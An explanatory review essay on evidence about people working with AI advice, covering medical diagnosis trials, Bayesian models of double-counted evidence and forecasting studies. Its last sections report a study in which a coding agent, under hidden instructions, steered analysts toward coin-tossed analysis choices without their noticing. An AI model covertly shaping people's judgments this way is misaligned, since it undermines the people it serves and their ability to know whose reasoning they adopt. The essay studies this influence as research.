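By 2026 it was hard to tell whether the effect of AI assistance depended on the kind of task or on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally at creation tasks. A manager who hears that "AI helps most with decisions" therefore has reason to ask whether it helps because of the kind of work or just because the AI is better at it.

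Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising. In a clinic, for example, the AI could predict which patients will miss their appointments and a receptionist could decide how to contact each one. In more than 95% of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, a person instead made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a margin of error far too wide to rely on. The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments with some division of labour.

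Explanations had no significant effect in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026. Language models can give explanations in ordinary sentences that mention facts the person had forgotten, and these may be more useful than explanations from older systems. Crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what professionals would gain.

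None of these comparisons shows cause and effect, because researchers who divide up the work may also choose more suitable tasks or recruit keener participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such features without adjusting for the number of tests. If division of labour had no link to synergy, chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as theirs ($p = 0.031$) in about one test in 32.

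### Trials with doctors

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, because chance decides who gets the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training. All could use their normal reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers.

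For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

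After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 added 2 percentage points to the doctors' scores, with a margin of error from −4 to 8 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors who already used language models more than once a month seemed to gain more, about 5 points, but there were too few of them to be sure.

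GPT-4's 92% is the share of points it earned on a form, not the share of diagnoses it got right, as commentators often imply. The form gave most of its credit for written reasoning, and language models tend to write thorough answers. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors who used it had to write their own, so some of the advantage of "GPT-4 alone" came from the researchers' work on its instructions.

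Doctors gained more from GPT-4 when they had to decide what to do for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment now or order another test. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five such cases, half of them with GPT-4. Experts wrote the scoring guides and revised them over several rounds to reach agreement. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, which reviews both trials, reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.2. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra thought, and busy doctors might not have that time.

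Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) mention a randomised trial by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), in which AI did not help doctors detect more growths during colonoscopies in ordinary care. The trial shows that a tool can provide no benefit when used with real patients, but it is weak evidence about advice on a diagnosis, because this kind of software marks suspicious spots on live video and is not a language model.

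Researchers at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a language model system, AMIE, with real patients who had already booked an urgent appointment. AMIE chatted with each patient, then wrote a summary for the doctor. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that 98 patients completed both the chat and the appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety, but the observers noted one invented claim and had to clarify something in five chats.

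Doctors filled in a questionnaire after 60 of the appointments. They had read AMIE's report beforehand in 44 of these cases, and in 33 of those 44 (75%) they said it had helped them prepare. Those 33 cases are only about a third of all the appointments. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether the doctors' diagnoses became more accurate.

Among these medical tasks, language models most clearly improved management decisions. They helped little, if at all, with diagnosis from written cases, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did no better with a language model than without one.

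### Forecasting and professional work

According to MIT Sloan, people with AI often did worse than the AI alone at tasks such as forecasting demand, spotting faked images and diagnosing patients. A shop that wants an accurate sales forecast might therefore do better to use the AI's number unchanged, provided the AI has the relevant facts. If the street outside will be closed for repairs next month, the owner should tell the AI before it makes the forecast, which is different from adjusting the number afterwards because it feels too low.

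Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers a wider range of professional work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and graders compared finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it. The best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the share for the previous year's models. Current models are a year newer and may do better.

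GDPval measured whether professionals or AI did better alone, and did not test them working together. Its results are still relevant because which of the two was better alone strongly predicted the results in the meta-analyses. GDPval also left out the work of specifying the task, since professionals had already written the instructions. Claims that AI does such jobs a hundred times faster and more cheaply therefore leave out the time people spend on writing instructions and checking the work.

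The time limit can also reverse the comparison. On a set of AI research problems that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Today's agents can work productively for much longer, but the example shows that a result from a one-hour experiment may not hold for a month-long project.

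### The case for letting the AI decide

If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the AI should decide alone when it is more accurate than a person with AI. When the 2024 analysis came out, Vaccaro similarly said that it is sometimes better to leave some tasks solely to AI and others solely to people. Adding a person also takes time and money, and patients may have to wait for a doctor whose involvement makes the diagnosis less accurate.

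Microsoft supplied strong evidence for the first half of this argument in October 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when it knows enough to make a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the results from the journal *Science*:

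| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 patients admitted through an emergency department | 80.3% | 46.8% |

An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used the same 304 difficult cases, and its 21 doctors averaged 20% accuracy. Margondai and colleagues rightly objected that these doctors could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) reports that doctors in the new study scored 22.3% without reference materials and 36.1% with them, which was still 47 points below the AI.

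Most of the AI's advantage came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, with tests costing an estimated $8,400 per patient. The panel of agents raised accuracy by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but made no significant difference in the emergency cases. It raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

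epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science* with similar results, in which OpenAI's older o1 model did better than doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department.

Microsoft compared the AI with doctors working without it. The AI did better, but this does not show that it would also do better than doctors who use it. That claim needs other evidence, such as the trial by Goh and colleagues and the 2024 finding that when an AI is stronger than people, adding people usually makes the results worse.

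A doctor would probably find it hard to improve on MAI-DxO's diagnoses. In 100 of the difficult cases, MAI-DxO would get about 83 right and 17 wrong. A doctor who overruled it in one in ten of the cases it had right would lose about eight correct diagnoses. To make up for that, the doctor would have to fix about half of its 17 mistakes, on cases that doctors usually get wrong when working alone.

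### Cases with a known answer

The doctors in the study worked alone from written text, without examining the patient or looking at scans. Difficult cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, and UA.News notes that the comparison included neither. A general practitioner who scores 36% alone might in practice recognise an unusual case and refer the patient to someone who would solve it. The study is therefore better evidence that the AI could replace a generalist working alone than that it could replace a hospital.

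Every case also had a diagnosis to find. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the emergency cases came from patients admitted to hospital, and that the researchers chose records with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Many people who see a doctor have nothing serious, and a test that leaves them out can't show how often the AI would recommend a biopsy for a healthy person.

Another program answered the AI's questions from each patient's file. When the file didn't contain an answer, the program could make one up, such as a test result that nobody had observed in the patient. Real patients forget things and misunderstand questions. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients benefited much more from language models than real people did.

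Some of the reference diagnoses were also wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the unchecked diagnoses were wrong as often, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%. Wrong reference answers tend to make the gap between a good diagnostician and a poor one look smaller, so these errors don't necessarily favour the AI.

For comparison, when AMIE was used with real patients, its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first three did in 75%. AMIE was a different system with a different mix of patients, and it had neither their full medical records nor a physical examination. But an AI that replaced the first appointment would also have to work without them.

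These objections weaken the claim that the AI would diagnose 80% of real patients correctly. They are less of a problem for the claim that it would do better than a generalist, since doctors also have to deal with forgetful patients and missing test results. Testing that second claim requires a trial in which the AI and generalists diagnose the same patients.

### Accuracy and the patient's interests

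The Microsoft study scored correct diagnoses and estimated the cost of tests, but a patient may care about other things as well. In the AMIE study, one clinician worried that seeing lymphoma, a cancer, on the list of possible diagnoses might have frightened the patient. The list may have been medically sound, but the study's measure of accuracy did not include its emotional effect on the patient. Evaluators also judged the doctors' plans for what to do next to be more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

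Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. On the difficult cases, doctors made almost four times as many mistakes as MAI-DxO. If the AI's mistakes were more than four times as harmful on average, the doctors would still be the safer choice. Nothing in the results suggests that the difference is that large, but ruling it out would require following the patients and recording what happened to them, as well as measuring diagnostic accuracy.

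This is a good argument for having people choose what the AI should aim for, but a weaker one for having them approve each diagnosis. A hospital could decide that missing a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, and instruct the AI to apply that rule to every patient, which it might do more consistently than a tired doctor. When a decision depends on the patient's own values, such as whether to choose a longer life or a more comfortable one, no general rule will do and somebody has to ask the patient.

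### Who answers for mistakes

If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital can only aim for augmentation, however well the AI would score alone. But accountability doesn't always require a person to make each decision. Hospitals already take responsibility for blood tests that machines analyse and no doctor recalculates. A hospital could do the same for an AI's diagnoses by measuring the AI's errors, compensating patients and switching it off when it fails. A doctor who has to sign a hundred diagnoses a day without time to check them is formally accountable but gives patients little protection.

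Diagnosis is harder to automate than a blood test, because the AI has to choose what to ask and patients may want someone to explain the result. In TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at an institute of Beth Israel Deaconess, says research suggests that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with the people who treat them. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years but still wants doctors to keep the central role. Under either view, the AI could work out the diagnosis while the doctor examines the patient, explains what the result means and agrees on a treatment. This would be the kind of division of labour that did better in the 2026 meta-analysis.

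Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess with consenting patients, alongside their normal treatment, and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The trial will address the doubts about simulated patients. To find out whether the AI should make the decisions itself, researchers would also have to let it do so for some patients, with a doctor ready to intervene, and compare their health with that of patients whose doctors used the AI only for advice.

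## Why advice helps some decisions and harms others

Results of experiments on AI advice probably vary so much partly because a second opinion can help a great deal or not at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the doctor's, 49 ill people and about 10 healthy ones get flags from both, so a patient with two flags has an 83% chance of being ill.

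Now suppose the AI reads the X-ray the same way the doctor does, so it always flags the same people. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe the chance is 83% and may start a dangerous treatment. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into two parts:

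$$\text{benefit} = \text{value of the AI's new information} - \text{cost of using it badly}.$$

Advice does harm when its drawbacks outweigh its value. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions and tests it on real data.

### Clues and weights

In Kong and colleagues' model, a person has to answer yes or no, and both answers are equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each hold some clues, such as a symptom or a test result. Each clue has a score, which is positive if the clue favours yes and negative if it favours no. The score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the clue would be if the answer were yes than if it were no, so the scores of independent clues can simply be added. If the person's clues add up to $\ell_H$ and the AI's to $\ell_A$, the person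 answers yes when

$$w_H \ell_H + w_A \ell_A > 0,$$

where $w_H$ and $w_A$ are the weights the person gives to each total. The result depends on four quantities:

- *Capability* ($t_H$ for the person, $t_A$ for the AI) is how strongly someone's clues point to the right answer on average.
- *Overlap* ($L$) is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- *Awareness* ($a$) is the share of that overlap that the person recognises, from 0 to 1.
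- *Trust* ($b$) multiplies the weight on the AI's evidence. It is 1 for someone who takes the evidence at face value and less than 1 for someone who discounts it.

The weights are then

$$w_H = \frac{t_H - aLt_A}{t_H - a^2L^2t_A}, \qquad w_A = b\,\frac{t_H(1 - aL)}{t_H - a^2L^2t_A}.$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to 1 gives the ideal weights. If the person already has all of the AI's clues, the ideal weight on the AI is zero. Someone who ignores overlap ($a = 0$) always gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of $b$.

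Some clues mislead, so the totals vary from case to case. They follow a bell curve, and a person alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{t_H/2})$, where $\Phi(r)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $r$ standard deviations above its average. Someone who ignores overlap and trusts the AI fully is right with probability $\Phi(r)$, where

$$r = \frac{t_H + t_A}{\sqrt{2(t_H + t_A + 2Lt_A)}}.$$

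The numerator is the average strength of the combined evidence, and the denominator is its random variation. Overlap appears only in the denominator, because a shared clue that happens to mislead does so twice.

### Counting a clue twice

Suppose the person has five equally informative clues and a capability of 1, and is right 76.0% of the time alone.

| What the AI knows | $t_A$ | $L$ | AI alone | Person with AI |
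|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the person's five clues | 0.2 | 1 | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| Two of the person's five clues | 0.4 | 1 | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| All five of the person's clues | 1 | 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Five clues the person doesn't have | 1 | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The first AI does harm by leading the person to count the same clue twice. Suppose four of the clues add up to +1.2 and the fifth is −1. The total is +0.2, so the person correctly leans towards yes. The AI has only the fifth clue and recommends no. The person treats this as new information, adds the −1 again, gets −0.8 and switches to no.

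The AI with two clues is more accurate on its own than the AI with one, but it leaves the person slightly less accurate because it distorts the balance among the five clues more. When the AI has all five, the person counts every clue twice, which preserves the balance and restores accuracy to 76.0% but makes the person far too confident. In the last row, the AI's evidence is all new, so the person is right to treat it as new and does better with the AI than either does alone.

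The harm in these examples is small. The formula implies that people who trust the AI fully can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, whatever their ability. Correlation neglect can therefore explain why redundant advice fails to help, but a large drop in accuracy would need another cause, such as giving the AI's evidence too much weight.

### When the person, the AI or both together do best

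Kong and colleagues work out which of the three options is most accurate for someone who ignores overlap: the person alone, the AI alone, or the person with the AI. With full trust, the person alone is best if $t_A < (2L - 1)t_H$, and the AI alone is best if

$$t_A > \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 8L}}{4L}\,t_H.$$

Between the two limits, the person with the AI is best. For the person who is right 76.0% of the time, the limits correspond to these accuracies for the AI:

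| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Always | Never |
| 0.5 | Never | AI below 81.6% | AI above 81.6% |
| 0.75 | AI below 69.1% | AI from 69.1% to 78.2% | AI above 78.2% |
| 0.9 | AI below 73.6% | AI from 73.6% to 76.8% | AI above 76.8% |

If at least half of the AI's clues are new to the person, even a weak AI helps. As more of its clues overlap with the person's own, the range of AI strength in which working together is best shrinks from both ends.

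A strong AI does better alone than with a person because the person keeps giving full weight to their own evidence, much of which the AI has already used. Someone who weighted the evidence ideally would never do worse than the AI, but they might not do better. If the AI already has every clue the person has, letting it decide alone loses no accuracy. The AI may have nearly all of those clues in some cases that consist entirely of written records, but this is much less likely when a doctor can examine the patient.

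The best level of trust depends on the AI and the task, because lower trust limits the harm from a redundant AI but also makes people underuse a good one. In the example, halving trust raises the person's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.6% with the redundant two-clue AI, but lowers it from 84.1% to 82.9% with the AI whose clues are all new.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work. If each new AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, and the person knows 60% of that pool, the overlap will stay at about 0.6 as the AI improves. The overlap changes when the AI gets a new kind of information, such as sensor readings, or when the person starts looking at different things. If the overlap stays fixed above one half, a task would typically be done best by people at first, then by people and AI together, and finally by the AI alone. This forecast assumes that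 people never learn to allow for overlap.

### The test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tried the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. They used only the workers who had first answered each question alone and stated their confidence, and only the conversations in which the AI recommended a definite option. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

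Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, from 61.2% to 82.4%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| The AI's own recommendations | 88.4% | 78.7% |

GPT-4o was in the region where the AI alone does best. For Llama, the difference between the AI alone and the AI working with people was small enough to be chance, so it was on the border between working together and leaving the decision to the AI. The workers responded to both AIs in much the same way, and they gained more from GPT-4o mainly because its recommendations were right more often.

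Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence 28.5% of the ideal weight. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up following it 70% of the time. A simulated rule with better calibrated trust followed it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. The same kind of rule lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes, and the rule couldn't.

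It isn't clear that the workers were too distrustful. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in about 50 attempts. The workers never saw that number, so they couldn't tell a question that GPT-4o always gets right from one it gets right half the time. This may partly explain why they underweighted the AI's evidence. The simulated rule used that number but still scored below the 88.4% that workers would have got by accepting every GPT-4o recommendation.

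It is also unclear from the data how aware people were of overlap. One estimation method put awareness at 0.315 and another at 1, the maximum. The methods also gave different results for which AI overlapped more with the workers. Kong and colleagues could reject the idea that workers ignored overlap completely, but not much else. By their preferred method, overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. ChatBench therefore supports the prediction that a sufficiently strong AI does better alone, but it didn't test whether weak, redundant advice makes people perform worse.

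A 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues provides better evidence that experts neglect overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that, in the model that best described how those radiologists used AI advice on X-rays, they ignored the overlap and also gave the advice too little weight. The two errors partly cancel out when the advice is redundant.

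### Whether people add up evidence

Kovach and colleagues tested how people combine advice with what they already believe. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

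The participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed it. On average, "over 21" stopped having a detectable effect once the participant's own estimate that the person was over 21 exceeded about 62%. If participants had added the advice to their own evidence, it would have moved them most when they were unsure. For example, if the AI is three times as likely to answer "over 21" when the person is over 21 as when they aren't, that answer should raise an estimate of 50% to 75%, but an estimate of 5% only to about 14%.

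Rules that don't add evidence described the average answers better. In one of them, a person moves part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the advice, and someone who already agrees doesn't change their belief.

In this experiment, the AI's agreement did not inflate people's confidence the way correlation neglect would predict. But double counting can change a yes-or-no answer only when the AI disagrees, and in those cases people shifted more than the formula would suggest. Double counting could therefore harm decisions more than the formula predicts and harm confidence less. The result may not apply to language models that explain their answers, because this AI gave no reasons and no indication of its confidence. Participants also differed, and fewer than half individually showed a clear point beyond which advice had no effect.

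### More than two answers

ChatBench questions have four options, which Kong and colleagues reduced to right and wrong. The model fits the data loosely. Its formula gives an accuracy of 84% for GPT-4o and 82% for Llama, but the actual figures were 88.4% and 78.7%, so Kong and colleagues relied on the observed scores. The three regions don't depend on having only two answers, since they also appear in Amin and colleagues' version, where the person estimates a quantity. In that version too, a weak AI does harm only if more than half of its clues are redundant. If one answer is more likely from the start, as with a rare disease, the regions where the person or the AI does best alone are at least as large as when both answers are equally likely.

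If a person and an AI both lean towards no on a yes-or-no question, combining their evidence can't produce a yes, but with three possible answers they can reach one that neither preferred. Suppose a doctor gives flu a 50% chance, pneumonia 45% and asthma 5%, while the AI gives asthma 50%, pneumonia 45% and flu 5%. If their evidence is independent and the three illnesses are equally common, the combined evidence favours pneumonia at about 80%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reaching such answers jointly as part of what makes a good team. A study that only records whether people switch to the AI's answer won't detect these answers.

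Kong and colleagues' model also requires the person to choose an option. In real work, "I don't know" is often the best answer because it leads to another test or a call to a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. The model's formula cannot count this effect as a loss.

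### When advice changes the question

In the model, the question is fixed, and the AI and the person both answer it. Chang and colleagues found that this often isn't so. People passed on the question more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations.

They looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that people using GPT-4o got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time, and no clear answer 43% of the time. People usually didn't open with a close rewording of the question. Often they asked something related but different, or left out information that a maths problem needed. Kong and colleagues' sample would exclude most of the conversations without a clear answer, and therefore many of the failures that began with a badly stated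 problem.

People's wording sometimes helped too. When people using GPT-4o correctly answered questions that it almost always failed alone, GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 49% of the conversations. The AI's capability therefore depends partly on what the person asks, rather than being a fixed number that the person only has to weigh correctly.

Advice can also change what the person is trying to decide. Suppose the manager of the doctors' clinic asks whether to double-book appointments. The AI recommends it, but also asks how reminders reach patients who have no mobile phone. The manager remembers the 300 patients with landlines, drops the idea and has reception phone those patients instead. The conversation changed the decision even though the manager gave the AI's recommendation no weight, whereas in the model, advice with no weight has no effect.

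This influence can also do harm. If the AI had suggested five ways to organise double booking, the manager might never have thought about the landlines. To detect this kind of harm, researchers would have to compare the questions people ask with and without advice, and judge which are better. Measuring overlap and trust wouldn't reveal it, because both describe evidence about a question that somebody has already chosen.

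### Not knowing how good the AI is

Kong and colleagues conclude that when a person with AI does worse than either alone, the person's behaviour must be at fault, since ideal weights would prevent it. To set those weights, the person needs to know how capable the AI is and how much it overlaps with them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a sensible person can do without knowing how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth.

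Their decision-maker wants a rule for using the AI that is certain not to do worse on average than ignoring it, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within some plausible range. Let $d$ be the least that the AI's forecasts might rise and fall with the truth, $g$ the most that its errors might rise and fall with the person's errors, and $n$ the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. For numerical forecasts, a rule with a guaranteed gain exists only if

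$$g < n\,d.$$

If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction to the person, $g$ is negative, and any AI with some known link to the truth will pass. If they tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be good enough to compensate, and the requirement is stricter for experts. For a novice whose forecasts are half noise, $g$ must be less than half of $d$, while for an expert whose forecasts are one-tenth noise, it must be less than a tenth of $d$. An expert who ignores a new AI with no track record may therefore be acting reasonably, even if the AI later proves useful.

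Byun and Wilder then compared the errors in human forecasts with those in GPT-5's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 is probably so high partly because all forecasters tend to get surprising events wrong. Asking the AI to reason differently or to look for what people had missed often lowered the correlation, but made it negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Even in that case, the guaranteed rule reduced the average squared error by only about 6%.

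Computer programs also struggle to tell when to prefer a person's answer to a model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. On 12.7% of the 3,957 items, groups of three people working without help were right and Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong. A program that picked the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Real programs, which chose between the answers based on how confident each side was, scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better of the two sources. So even without human bias, there can be useful evidence on both sides and no good way to tell which to follow.

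Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors matched the AI's more closely when they had its help. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time after seeing a short list of Sonnet's suggestions, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. If the suggestions caused the drop, which this comparison doesn't prove, then the shared errors come partly from the advice, and a hospital or company that counts an assisted person's agreement as a second opinion may be counting the AI's opinion twice.

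## How advice changes choices and confidence

Advice from an AI can change which option someone picks, the reasons they give for it, and how sure they feel. Suppose the manager of the doctors' clinic wants to know whether text reminders worked, and the AI suggests comparing this spring's missed appointments with last spring's. The manager agrees, repeats to the doctors the AI's argument that this "allows for the time of year", and feels confident in the result. The comparison is sensible, but a bus strike this spring also made patients miss appointments. The manager never thought of comparing the clinic with its neighbour, which had the same strike and no reminders.

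People can follow advice they doubt, or repeat an adviser's argument without becoming more confident. Experiments therefore have to measure choices, reasons and confidence separately.

### Fifty analysts and a series of coin tosses

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) points out that people who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. They expect the agent to write the code and run the numbers while they decide what to measure and how to interpret unclear results. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the paper behind the post, tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

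The study's 50 participants were analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse invented data about a farming cooperative that had an advisory programme for its members. They had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

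Along the way they made four choices, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants knew nothing about the coin tosses. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the results for each choice:

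| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count farms by how much they produce | 90% |
| Comparison method | Adjust for differences between farms, or compare how much each group changed over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

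If the agent had no influence, these figures would be about 50%, whatever the analysts preferred. Even if all of them preferred yield per hectare, the coin flip would select it only half the time. The figures actually averaged 86%, so an option was about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% against 14%).

All but the comparison method help to determine the estimand, so the agent was influencing the problem specification as well as the calculation.

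The way analysts average results can change what they recommend. Suppose a cooperative has two farms. The large one produces 900 tonnes and gains 1% from the programme, and the small one produces 100 tonnes and gains 11%. If both farms count equally, the average gain is 6%. If they count by production, it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2\%$. The analysts had a threshold of 3–4% for a worthwhile programme, so counting farms equally would favour expanding it, while counting by production would favour ending it. Both methods are valid, but the first measures the average member's gain and the second measures the change in the total harvest.

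According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion by then. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first figure or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it.

But the agent also changed minds. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. These percentages probably come from only about 50 of the roughly 200 decisions, so they are less precise than the overall 86%, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

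### Less influence on the final recommendation

A fifth coin toss determined whether the agent favoured expanding the programme or ending it. When it favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. This difference could be due to chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that it was statistically significant in a simple comparison ($p = 0.037$) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics ($p = 0.069$), and that both tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

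By this stage the analysts had a number and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less room to persuade them. The agent may also have made some people more willing to recommend a policy that their own estimate counted against. The increase was 23 percentage points, but the sample was so small that this could also be due to chance ($p = 0.110$).

The weaker effect is less reassuring than it looks, because the number itself depended on the earlier choices. Among participants who clearly recommended expanding or ending the programme, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the coin tosses for the four earlier choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They hadn't committed to this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating with more people. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an agent that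 influences what analysts measure can affect their conclusion without arguing for it.

### Arguments that came from the agent

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Yet they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

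The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally talk about hectares. A doctor explaining why a patient needs antibiotics doesn't usually name the lecturer who taught them about infections. The omission is a problem for readers of the explanation, who can't tell whether the analyst weighed both options or heard about only one.

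Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide to the agent's influence. Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced those who saw the recommendation as their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views. Those who followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the others, although they may have heard only one side of each choice. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

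An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, draws a related distinction between a scientist's skill at noticing that a particular suggestion is wrong and their skill at noticing that their whole sense of the problem has shifted. The analysts' experience would have helped them spot wrong suggestions, but it gave them less protection against arguments that contained no errors.

### Assigned preferences and ordinary ones

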